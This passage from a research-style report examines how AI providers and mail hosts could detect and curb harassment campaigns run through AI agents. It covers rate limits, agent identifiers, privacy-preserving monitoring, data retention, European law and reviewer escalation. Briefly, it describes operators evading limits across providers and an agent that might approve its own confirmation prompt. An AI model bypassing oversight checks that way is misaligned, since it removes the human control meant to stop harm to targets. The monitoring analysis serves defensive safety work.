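Many users preferred a "panic button" built by volunteers. A streamer under attack could press it to clear the chat and restrict who could write, and undo the restrictions afterwards. Twitch didn't release its own version, Shield Mode, until November 2022.

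Instagram's Limits feature similarly lets a user temporarily hide comments and message requests from accounts that don't follow them or only recently started to. Davis lists it among Instagram's safety tools but gives no figures on its effect. A temporary restriction suits a raid or a pile-on, but the teacher would have to leave it on all month.

### Limits on agents

Existing limits on email would not affect the teacher's harasser. Google and Microsoft have special rules for anyone who sends their users around 5,000 or more emails a day, but the campaign involves only three. A mail host could set a lower limit for OpenAI's Dots agents if the email addresses planned for them are recognisable, but it could not do this for agents that write from their users' own mailboxes.

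An AI provider can set a more precise limit, because it may know that all 15 accounts belong to one operator. It could use the ledger proposed earlier to keep a token bucket for each pair of operator and target. If each bucket held five tokens and gained one a week, the agent could carry out at most 9 of its 240 acts against the teacher in 30 days. The limit would not affect the shop, which sends each customer one message.

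A reporter who asks a hospital manager for comment a dozen times in three weeks would reach the rate limit after about eight requests. Her agent could then ask her to approve each further message, which would take her a few seconds. For an inattentive operator, the same approval prompt might be the first sign that an agent had been writing to one person every day.

This limit, like the ledger, would not have stopped the single article about Scott Shambaugh. An operator could also get around it by using several providers or a downloaded model.

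### Identifiers for agents

Receiving services could also set limits per operator if agents carried some form of identification. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers that link an agent to any sub-agents it creates and let a service restrict one harmful agent without blocking others. Ordinary login tokens can't do this because they don't connect what an agent does at different companies. If the teacher's 15 accounts shared an identifier, the school's mail host could recognise 90 emails as coming from one source. A cap of three unanswered emails per source would then block 87 of them.

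A sender limit is hard to enforce if one operator can have 15 identifiers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers cryptographically generated identifiers, which are unique without a central registry, but an operator can still generate as many as they like. A limit would need identifiers tied to something harder to obtain in bulk, such as a payment method or a verified phone number.

Services would also have to decide how to treat messages without an identifier, most of which come from people. If a mail host delays them, everyone who writes their own email has to wait longer for it to arrive. If it doesn't, a hostile operator can avoid the delay by leaving the identifier out.

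None of this is close to general use. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating a task to an agent, and that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable for what an autonomous agent does.

### Who bears the cost

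Rate limits also affect honest people, some much more than others. Someone who can't type may rely on an agent for all their correspondence. If a mail host slows every message from an agent, that person waits longer than others to reach the same doctor or school. It is better to count unanswered messages to one recipient, however they were written, because a disabled parent who asks one question would never reach the limit.

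Sign-up checks are harder to make fair. Twitch doesn't accept landlines or internet phone numbers, because internet numbers are too easy to get in bulk. A viewer without a mobile phone can watch channels that require phone verification but can't chat in them. Streamers can exempt subscribers and older accounts, which helps regular viewers but not newcomers.

Small businesses are easier to protect. Most of the shop's messages answer customers who wrote first, so they don't count as contact from a stranger. The landlord who sends 20 rent reminders has an existing relationship with the tenant, but the tenant doesn't reply. Confirming some of the later reminders by hand would be a modest burden for the landlord, and would give him a chance to notice that the rent has arrived.

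Activists could lose far more, because their messages often have to arrive before a decision is made. If 400 residents each emailed a councillor about a road closure, delivering all the emails under a cap of three a day from strangers would take 134 days. A mail host could instead deliver them immediately as one bundle, with the number of senders at the top. The councillor would be interrupted once and still learn how many people objected.

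Phone checks and identifiers also make it harder to write anonymously, for example when a pupil wants to report a teacher for abuse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users. Giving an operator a different code at each receiving service would partly address this. The school's mail host could see that 15 accounts shared a code and limit their emails without learning whose code it was. But it couldn't match that code with the one at a review site, so nobody would connect the 90 emails with the 60 reviews.

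## What pattern detection costs in privacy

Giving an operator a different code at each service protects privacy because nobody can link the records, but a campaign detector has to link them. It also has to keep them longer than a filter for single messages would, and sort them by the person they concern. This creates an index of people whom a company's customers write to or talk about, most of whom never agreed to be in it.

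### What the detector has to keep

A filter can read an email, score it and discard it within a second. The ledger proposed for AI providers instead keeps a dated record of every act, grouped by pair of operator and target.

Suppose a million operators use a provider's agents, and each operator's agent writes to or about 20 people a month. If the provider keeps one record for each operator and person, it has 20 million records. If 1 operator in 10,000 is running a campaign against one person, only 100 of those records involve a campaign, so the provider keeps about 200,000 records for each campaign it could find.

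The ledger can also expose private information about people who aren't being targeted. If a man's agent arranges his mother's appointments at a cancer clinic, the ledger links her name to the clinic. He accepted the provider's terms, but she may not know the provider exists.

### Who else could use the index

A stalker would find such an index very useful. Someone who has moved and changed jobs to escape an ex-partner may still appear in messages sent by her new landlord's agent or her solicitor's agent. The ex-partner could get her entry in the index by breaking into the system or bribing an employee. European law entitles people to a copy of their own data, so the ex-partner could also pose as her and request it.

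In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, after prosecutors showed that he had looked up information on critics of the Saudi government. An index of agent actions by target would save such an employee work, because it would also show who writes to those critics.

Employers may be able to read the monitoring data without breaking in, because some AI providers now let business customers store it themselves. If an employee uses the company's agent to document harassment by her manager, a detector could flag her repeated messages about the manager to the company that employs them both.

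A provider can reduce these risks by limiting what staff can look up in the ledger. The detector only has to report which pages have passed the threshold, so nobody needs to be able to search for a name or open a page that hasn't passed. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar controls on stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, usually after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

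A court can override internal controls, however. In 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Most users' conversations had nothing to do with copyright.

### Summaries that leave individuals out

One way to reduce the cost is to show staff only summaries of large groups. Anthropic's Clio does this, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. Four layers protect privacy:

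1. The first model leaves out private details, including names.
2. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The second model also leaves out private details.
4. A third model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text's privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant it could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples.

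These results describe ordinary conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a deliberate attack and showed that an attacker who could plant conversations in a local copy of Clio could extract the medical history from up to 65% of invented patients' chats. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, and Anthropic reviewed every category by hand before sharing it. That protection can make the results less accurate. Anthropic notes that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

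With all four layers on, Clio would not find the schoolteacher's harasser. If one customer account ran all 240 acts, Clio would either discard them because their group had too few accounts or mix them with letters from real parents. Its summaries might show that letters of complaint to schools had become more common, which could help a safety team decide what to look for. But they would not name the teacher, so the team would not know whom to protect.

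When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final check, links the results to accounts, and lets only a few authorised staff see them. Used this way, Clio exposed a network of accounts that generated keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The network was large and repeated one task, so it was easier to find than a campaign against one person. If the models still leave out names in this mode, nobody can count the acts aimed at each person without going back to the conversations.

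### Differential privacy

Clio's layers depend on models following instructions. *Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding random noise so that the result barely depends on any one record. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be the method that produces the published result. For every possible set of results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) in *E*] + δ

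A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, adds noise to the size of each group, and skips groups that seem too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

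The table shows how many topics survived, compared with summaries made without the guarantee. Each ε total is the sum of the amounts used at each step, including building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 0.723 |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 0.271 |
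| High | 5 | 148 | 0.078 |

Even the "high" setting permits a large change in theory, though these are worst-case limits. At that setting, Urania produced about 300 summaries instead of 3,700. Models comparing summaries of the same conversations still picked Urania's 62–70% of the time, so the remaining summaries were not worse. The rarer topics had probably disappeared, but Liu and colleagues could not determine which ones.

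Google has used Urania to study how people generate and edit images, which *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes as some of the most private material users upload. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with other methods that have the same kind of guarantee. These uses all concern overall patterns, where losing one person's records doesn't matter.

For a campaign detector, that one person's records are the whole point. Suppose the guarantee covers everything an operator does, and let *E* be an alarm about that operator. The formula then says

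chance of detection ≤ *e*^ε × chance of a false alarm + δ

Under operator-level differential privacy with ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector could catch at most 0.27% of campaigns. A better algorithm can't avoid this limit, because hiding whether an operator is in the data also hides what the operator did.

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation but not all of a user's activity together, and this weaker protection still allows detection. A provider could add noise to each page's count in the ledger, typically about five acts up or down. If it checked each page once a month, adding or removing one act would change the probability of an alarm by a factor of at most 1.22 (ε = 0.2). The teacher's page, with 240 acts, would still exceed a threshold of 100 almost every time. Among 20 million pages with 10 acts each, the noise would probably not raise any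 above the threshold.

Noisy counts can reveal the campaign while hiding whether a parent sent one particular email. But they protect the parent's privacy only from people who see the alarms, because the provider would still hold the true counts, the names and the conversations.

### Hashed names that expire

A provider can make the stored names harder to read by hashing them. A hash function turns a name into a fixed string of characters, and nobody can run it backwards. Hashing alone gives little protection, because an intruder can hash every name in a phone book and look for matches.

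A keyed hash adds a secret, which the provider can keep on separate hardware. An intruder who copies the ledger but not the key can't test names against its entries. If the provider also replaces the key every 30 days and destroys the old one, the provider can no longer look up a name in old entries or link those entries to new ones.

Changing the key resets every count, which can delay detection. If the teacher's campaign began 12 days before a change, the count would reach 96 acts and return to zero. It would then pass 100 on day 25 instead of day 13. The provider could avoid this delay by using two 30-day keys that start 15 days apart and recording each act under both. Any 13-day stretch would then fall within the life of one key.

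Neither arrangement would detect a campaign as slow as James Florence's, at about three messages a month. Keeping the keys longer would make that possible, but it would also keep millions of entries unrelated to any campaign searchable for longer.

Hashing also doesn't remove the need to read messages. "The Year 9 maths teacher" and the teacher's full name produce unrelated hashes, so a model first has to work out that they mean the same person. Two providers that want to compare targets also need a shared key, and anyone who can use that key can check whether a particular name is in the ledger.

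### Counting complaints without reading messages

Encrypted messaging services can't read messages to find out who they are about. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system, FACTS, that counts complaints instead. The server can see what a message says and who first sent it only after enough recipients have complained.

The server keeps a table of zeros and ones. Each message has its own random set of positions in the table. The message's recipients can work out these positions, but the server can't. When someone complains about the message, their app changes one of its positions from 0 to 1. Each user can change only a few positions in the whole table, so one person can't pass as many complainants. Once enough of a message's positions contain a 1, the next complainant's app reveals the message.

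All messages share the table, so the server can't tell which one a complaint is about. The counts are approximate, with an error below 3% in most realistic conditions, and a 12-megabyte table is enough for millions of messages. The server does learn who is complaining, so if someone complains just after receiving a message, it can guess which message caused the complaint.

FACTS works best when it takes hundreds of complaints to reveal a message, which suits rumours. Liu and colleagues argue that a message only a few people receive has less impact and deserves more privacy, but this doesn't hold in the teacher's case. Each of the 90 emails is different and goes to one school, where only a few people could complain about it. Lowering the threshold to one complaint would solve this, but it would also let anybody who receives a leaked document expose its source.

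A similar idea might work between services. Each service that receives a complaint about the teacher could encrypt its report and attach one share of the key. Under secret sharing, any three shares rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it. Nobody could read the reports until the mail host, a review site and the education office had each filed one. This is an untested sketch, and the services would still need a common keyed hash to recognise that the reports concern the same teacher.

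### Looking only at metadata

Metadata records who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote. It is enough to show that 15 unfamiliar accounts keep writing to one inbox. In the teacher's case, it would connect the 50 public replies and any reviews on the teacher's own page. It would not show that emails to the school office concern the teacher, because the office receives mail about everyone.

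Metadata also can't show why someone is writing, so a reporter's dozen requests for comment look the same as a dozen pointless questions. A list of contacts can reveal as much as a letter if it includes a divorce lawyer or a helpline for abused women.

| Method | What it protects | Main loss | Can it find one target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, all layers on | Individuals and small groups, without a formal guarantee | Rare behaviour | No, only trends |
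| Clio for safety work | Little, apart from limits on staff access | Names, if the summaries omit them | Perhaps, for large campaigns |
| Urania | Any single conversation, with a formal guarantee | Most topics at the strictest setting | No, only trends |
| Ledger with noisy counts | Any single act, from people who see the alarms | Very little at a threshold of 100 | Yes |
| Keyed hashes that expire | Names, from anyone without the key | Slow campaigns | Yes |
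| FACTS | Messages with few complaints | Messages with few recipients | Only if many people get the same message |
| Metadata only | Content | Purpose, and acts that only mention the target | Sometimes |

### How long AI providers keep records

Every method that can detect a campaign against one person needs some record of past actions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main published terms differ by product and contract.

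| Terms | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface (API), default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, default | Prompts and responses for at least 30 days |
| Anthropic, conversations flagged as breaking its rules | The conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven |
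| Anthropic, zero-retention contract | Safety classifier results, and content only where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse |
| OpenAI, zero-retention contract | No prompts or responses, with a narrow exception for suspected child abuse images |

Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms both include the two-year period for flagged conversations. This keeps evidence longest in the cases that a content filter already catches. An explicit threat could stay on file for two years, while a business customer's 240 polite acts might be deleted after a month because none was flagged. Thirty days of records would cover the teacher's whole campaign but only about three of Florence's messages.

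OpenAI can keep its logs longer when reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. This exception could cover the teacher, but only if someone at OpenAI learned of the campaign before the logs expired.

Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic still has the classifier results. In the teacher's case, these would be 240 low scores, and nothing in them would show that the acts concerned the same person.

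Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced the 30-day minimum for its strongest models because some misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. The document's examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, not harassment.

Many business customers objected to the 30-day rule, so Anthropic built a system that lets them keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated checks look for patterns over a rolling period and send alerts to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a public test version launched in November. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can also get zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time.

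OpenAI began rolling out a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. When OpenAI itself stores customers' content, it encrypts the content with keys the customer controls.

Both systems could in principle keep a ledger, but the customer who receives the alerts may be the harasser or the harasser's employer. A person with an ordinary subscription would be easier to investigate. Zero retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

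### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people in the ledger as well as the customers who put them there. A company needs a legal basis for processing their data. Since it can't ask 20 million people for consent, it would probably rely on *legitimate interest*, which involves three questions:

- Does the company, or someone else, have a legitimate interest? The teacher's interest in not being harassed counts here.
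- Is the processing necessary? If keyed hashes would work as well as plain names, a company will struggle to justify plain names.
- Do the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it? The answer depends partly on how long the company keeps the data, who can see them and what people would reasonably expect.

*Purpose limitation* means that a company must collect data for a specific purpose and cannot later use them for an incompatible one. A provider that built a ledger to stop harassment could not lawfully use it for advertising or to sell background checks. It would also have to delete entries once they were no longer needed to stop harassment.

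Scoring an operator's behaviour to predict whether they are a harasser is likely to count as *profiling* under the GDPR. The operator can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The GDPR also restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made without real human involvement.

Three other rules may be harder to satisfy. A company can't rely on legitimate interest alone to process data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or union membership, and letters about people often contain such details. A company must normally tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, although it may be exempt if telling them would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose of the processing. An AI provider often handles business customers' data only on their instructions, and if it joins records from different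 customers for its own reasons, it takes on full responsibility for that use.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognises detecting and preventing crime as a legitimate interest that needs no balancing test. Harassment is a crime in Britain, so detecting it can qualify, but the data processing must still be necessary.

The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store. It doesn't bar voluntary monitoring, and good-faith checks don't by themselves remove a company's protection from liability. It is less clear whether an AI agent's provider counts as an intermediary. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing, and this duty could give them a reason to look for campaigns against individuals.

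Courts can still order monitoring in a specific case, within limits. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian politician's complaint about an insulting Facebook post. It held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones if Facebook didn't have to make its own assessment of them. The ruling wouldn't help the teacher much, because deciding whether a new question about homework belongs to the campaign requires that kind of assessment.

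Private messages have stronger protection. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone from storing or monitoring other people's communications without the users' consent, with limited exceptions. The directive covers webmail and messaging apps, and it protects metadata as well as content, so a metadata-only detector isn't automatically lawful. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let services scan for child sexual abuse, but not for harassment. The directive applies more clearly to the school's mail host than to an AI provider, which receives the operator's instructions directly and isn't carrying a message between two people.

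### The case against, and the victims' case

Opponents of such monitoring worry that people will stop saying legitimate things if they know someone is tracking them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden disclosures about US surveillance. The study concerned reading under government surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about AI providers. But unpaid kitchen staff who ask an agent to help with their complaints might well stop if they learned that it kept a record on their employer.

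Pattern detection would also flag innocent people. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details. A detector that looks for named people would face this problem constantly.

The other main objection is function creep, where a system built for one purpose gradually acquires others. Once a company has an index of whom people write about, it can easily search that index for leakers, union organisers or critics of a government. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost only about $49 in 2024. In Europe, the legal principle of purpose limitation forbids many such uses, but a company can break the law or operate elsewhere, and a government can change the law.

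Victims can reply that a lack of monitoring also threatens privacy. The teacher's harasser uses a list of the teacher's contacts every day, and strict deletion rules mainly protect that list. The woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe needed a court order to obtain her ex-boyfriend's chat logs. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, most of the evidence would have been gone before she sued.

Without monitoring, the target also has to detect the campaign, which takes time and confidence that many harassed people don't have. But victims in hiding have more to fear from a leaked index than almost anyone, so more monitoring serves only some of their interests.

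Both sides might accept an index limited to people who ask to be in it. If 1 person in 1,000 asked, and those people appeared in the ledger about as often as everyone else, its 20 million pages would shrink to about 20,000. The provider could also search the logs it already keeps, so if the teacher asked on day 20, it would find 160 acts at once. The provider would have to check that the request came from the teacher and guard the list closely, because the list would name people who fear harassment. The teacher would also have to know which AI provider to ask, and the 90 emails from 15 strangers might not reveal that.

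## From an alarm to a decision

After an alert, someone at the company still has to decide whether the activity is a campaign and what to do about it. If nobody does, even a good detector is useless. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes a father's lawsuit against Google alleging that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the son's account drew 38 flags in five weeks, and Google never restricted it.

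### What the reviewer needs to see

Moderators often have to decide quickly and with little context. Suppose a company sends the schoolteacher's campaign to its reviewers as 240 separate items. Like the filter, the reviewers judge each polite email or two-star review on its own, and they correctly decide that it breaks no rule. At 30 items a day, the review takes eight working days and costs much more than the filter, but the campaign continues.

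The reviewer needs one file for the whole pattern. If the AI provider's ledger raised an alarm on day 13, the file might look like this:

| Part of the file | In the teacher's case | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of acts, with channels, recipients and senders' names | 104 acts in 13 days under 15 names | Whether any ordinary purpose needs this much contact |
| Reasons for thinking the acts concern one person | The teacher's full name in some, the school and subject in others | Whether the software has merged two people |
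| Reasons for thinking one operator is responsible | A single customer account | Whether 15 real people are behind the names |
| Replies and refusals | The school's answer about late homework, and the later emails that ask again | Whether the operator ignored an answer |
| The operator's instructions | The goal set on the first day | What the contact is for |
| A random sample of the operator's other activity | Whatever else the account does | Whether this contact is part of a normal business |
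| Innocent explanations, with the evidence for and against each | "A parent with a complaint" doesn't explain 15 names | Whether a second reviewer would agree |

The random sample matters because a file containing only acts about one person makes any operator look obsessed. A debt collector's 20 reminders to one tenant look less like a campaign if the collector also sent 20 to each of 300 other tenants.

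Before choosing a response, the reviewer should write down the innocent explanations and look for a fact that would confirm or rule out each one. Often the quickest way is to ask the operator. A reporter can name her editor, and a residents' group can produce the list of people who agreed to its letters. The reviewer should ask for something the company can check, because an agent can also write its operator a convincing excuse.

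A company can have the complete record of a case and still judge it by the wrong criteria. OpenAI sends cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. If those criteria deal mainly with violence, a reviewer could follow them correctly and still dismiss the teacher's case.

### The target's report

The target can supply the strongest single piece of evidence, because only the target receives contact through every channel. The target's report can also establish that the contact is unwanted, which a company often can't infer from the messages. Davis and Bhattacharyya give an example in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, where a crude greeting is a joke between close friends but can be harmful when several people post it on someone's page.

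For some content, such as unwanted pages, groups and events about a private individual, Meta requires a report from the target or an authorised representative. A union or colleague could therefore make the report for a teacher who can't face rereading 50 replies. But Meta's published estimate of how much bullying people see excludes everything that needs such a report, so a campaign of polite messages could grow considerably without affecting the estimate.

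Relying on reports also shifts work to people who are already under strain. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, written with the technology nonprofit Meedan, draws on three years of conversations with writers, journalists and creators about reporting abuse to social networks. One of them, the writer Jaclyn Friedman, kept filing reports because not reporting felt worse, although she saw "no transparency or accountability". PEN America calls the reporting system "deeply flawed", but it campaigns for writers and spoke to people with reason to complain, so its report is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often problems occur.

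Evidence is a particular problem for targets. *"You have to prove the threat is real"* (Goyal, Park and Vasserman, 2022), a study with 27 female journalists and activists, divides a target's needs into four stages: prevention, monitoring, crisis and recovery. The researchers also built a prototype tool to help with the last two. Other researchers built a tool that collects harassing messages from Facebook Messenger and lets a woman share them with people she knows, in a form that shows they are authentic.

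Some platforms' evidence rules have made harassment harder to prove. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) found that Twitter wanted links to the offending posts and rejected screenshots. A harasser could therefore delete a post once the target had seen it, leaving the target with no evidence Twitter would accept. Twitter's procedures may have changed since then, but screenshots have become less trustworthy because anyone can now generate a convincing fake.

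A certificate from the platform would be stronger evidence than a screenshot. In *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, Hakami, Shafin and colleagues (2025) propose that platforms issue certificates of abuse, tell victims how their case is progressing, and alert them when several accounts belong to one person. That alert would help the teacher most, since it would connect the 15 names. The proposal follows a survey of 230 students at one American institution, three-quarters of them men, and interviews with 15 people. Some participants had faced abusers who followed them from one platform to another. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed system works at scale.

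### Reporting to an AI provider without an account

An outsider can reach an AI provider, as Jane Doe did when she notified OpenAI about her ex-boyfriend, but her experience shows that a prompt reply doesn't guarantee action.

A useful form would ask for one complete message instead of a history of the whole campaign. The provider could search its logs of sent messages for the same text, find the customer account that produced it, and look for other acts concerning the teacher. One email could lead to all 240 acts. A target who doesn't know which provider to ask could send the same email to several, and those with no match would have nothing to investigate. The method fails if the operator edited the text before sending it, if the logs have expired, or if the provider keeps no logs under the customer's contract.

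The provider should not tell anyone who files a report whose account it found. Otherwise, an employer who received an anonymous complaint could paste it into the reporting form to find out who wrote it. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The policy isn't meant for requests from users or parties to a lawsuit. A target who wants to know the operator's name would therefore have to go through the police or a court, which is slow but protects the anonymous complainant.

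A Canadian government bill would require social media and AI chatbot services to assess users' reports of harmful content within 24 hours, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. A new commission would handle complaints. The bill had only reached its first reading in June 2026, and its list of harmful content includes bullying a child but not harassing an adult. The 24-hour deadline also suits reports of a single image better than reports of a pattern, because a reviewer short of time will be tempted to judge only the email attached to the report.

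### When the report is the weapon

Harassers also file reports. The mass-reporting network that Meta removed in Vietnam relied on volume, but the Chinese operation that OpenAI described also tried to make individual reports more convincing. The ChatGPT user suggested that operators had attached AI-generated "screenshots" to some false reports. The user also quoted an official as saying that operators had forged papers from a US county court and presented them to a social media company, hoping it would take something down. The official said the operators hadn't completed the attempt.

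A company should count the acts it can verify rather than the reports it receives, because otherwise it will review whoever has the most enemies first. An AI provider is well placed to do this because it has its own logs. If someone falsely accuses a customer's agent of sending 90 emails, the log will show that the agent didn't send them, no matter how many forged screenshots or false reports the provider receives.

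The log doesn't help when a hostile complaint describes real acts. A hospital manager can truthfully complain that a journalist's agent has contacted him a dozen times. The reviewer then has to return to the innocent explanations, and shouldn't give the complaint extra weight just because the manager is senior or has a lawyer.

Hakami and colleagues would charge people who file abusive reports for the cost of checking them. That might deter a bored teenager, but a state agency could pay, and an honest target who isn't sure of the evidence might not report. Giving less weight to future reports from someone who has repeatedly lied harms honest people less, although an attacker can start again with a new account.

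### Choosing a measure

A company doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and closing an account. These six measures run roughly from mild to severe:

| Measure | What it would do for the teacher | Cost if the operator is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent's contact with one person | Cut eight items a day to perhaps one a week | A delay |
| Ask the operator to confirm each further act | Make the operator take responsibility for continuing | A few seconds each time |
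| Block the agent from contacting that person | Stop the emails and replies from this agent | The operator has to write by hand |
| Suspend the account | Stop everything the agent does through this provider | Loss of a service, and perhaps of a business's main tool |
| Warn the target | Reveal that 15 names have one source | Exposure of a reporter's or victim's private activity |
| Refer the case to the police | Start an investigation | A visit from the police, and possibly worse |

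Stronger evidence should justify a stronger measure. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is a campaign, *B* the harm that the measure would spare a real target, and *C* the harm that it would do to an innocent operator. The measure is worth taking if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*

The left side is the odds that the activity is a campaign. In the earlier example, overlapping clues gave odds of 2 to 1. If blocking contact would do half as much harm to an innocent operator as it would prevent for a real target, the odds only have to exceed 1 to 2, so the provider should block. For suspension, *B* should include only the harm that blocking would not already prevent. If suspension would do ten times that much harm to an innocent operator, the odds have to exceed 10 to 1, so the provider should wait for more evidence before suspending.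 The weights are invented, and no company can measure them precisely, but the formula shows why the same file can justify blocking but not suspension.

The mildest measures can start before the review ends. If a review takes three days, pausing the agent's contact with the teacher during that time prevents 24 acts. A reporter whose agent is paused by mistake waits three days or sends the email herself.

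Asking for confirmation works only if a person answers. An agent that can operate its owner's browser might approve its own request, so the provider should send the question somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the owner's phone. The question should also describe the pattern of actions, because an owner asked to approve one email about homework will probably approve it, but might hesitate on learning that the agent has already acted 104 times in 13 days.

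Some evidence suggests that such prompts change behaviour. Davis and Bhattacharyya report that when Instagram warned people that a comment might be bullying, they edited or deleted it about half the time. The figure comes from the company and has no comparison group, and an edited comment isn't necessarily kinder. Someone with a month-long grudge is also less likely to reconsider than someone who typed in anger.

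A block on contact should cover messages to the teacher and messages to the school about the teacher. Stopping the agent from writing any review or article about the teacher would restrict speech more, so it needs separate evidence, such as the use of several false names on one review site.

A suspended operator can open another account. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, despite a system meant to detect returning offenders. Suspension can also hinder a police report, according to the 2015 Twitter research, so a company should save the case file before it closes an account.

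Warning the target comes after suspension in the table because nobody can take a warning back. A mistaken warning could tell a hospital manager that a reporter is investigating him, or tell a stalker that his ex-girlfriend is collecting evidence against him. Unless someone is in danger, a warning should wait until a reviewer has ruled out innocent explanations like these. The warning need not identify the operator. For the teacher, one sentence confirming that a single source sent the messages would be enough to show a head teacher.

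### Notice and appeals

The company's notice should tell the operator that it objects to the acts taken together, and give their number, the period they covered and the number of names used. "Your email of 12 May broke our rules" would be false if that email was harmless. The notice shouldn't mention a report from the target, because the operator might retaliate. An operator who has harassed only one person can still guess who reported them, so the company should ask the target about safety before sending the notice.

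Sometimes the safest measure is one the harasser doesn't notice. Instagram's Restrict feature lets a user stop a bully from seeing or interacting with their posts without the bully knowing. Such secrecy is reasonable when a target controls their own page. But a company that secretly limits a customer's agent gives an innocent customer no chance to object, so it should keep the limit secret only while disclosure would endanger someone.

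OpenAI lets people appeal a decision and then reviews it again. In a campaign case, the second reviewer should be someone other than the person who made the original decision, and needs the same complete file. If the appeal contains only the last email and the operator's explanation, the reviewer will see a polite question from a plausible customer and restore the account. If the operator offers a new explanation, such as a debt or a family dispute, the target may be the only person who can say whether it is true. The company can ask the target about that claim without sharing the whole appeal.

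### Police referral and the duty to warn

In April 2026 OpenAI said that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It had loosened its criteria after deciding in June 2025 not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who killed eight people the following February. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers them, that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI would refer the attacker's account today. She also promised Canadian police a direct contact. The Next Web (2026) notes that these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

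Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" in the cases it describes, but the report's introduction doesn't define the phrase.

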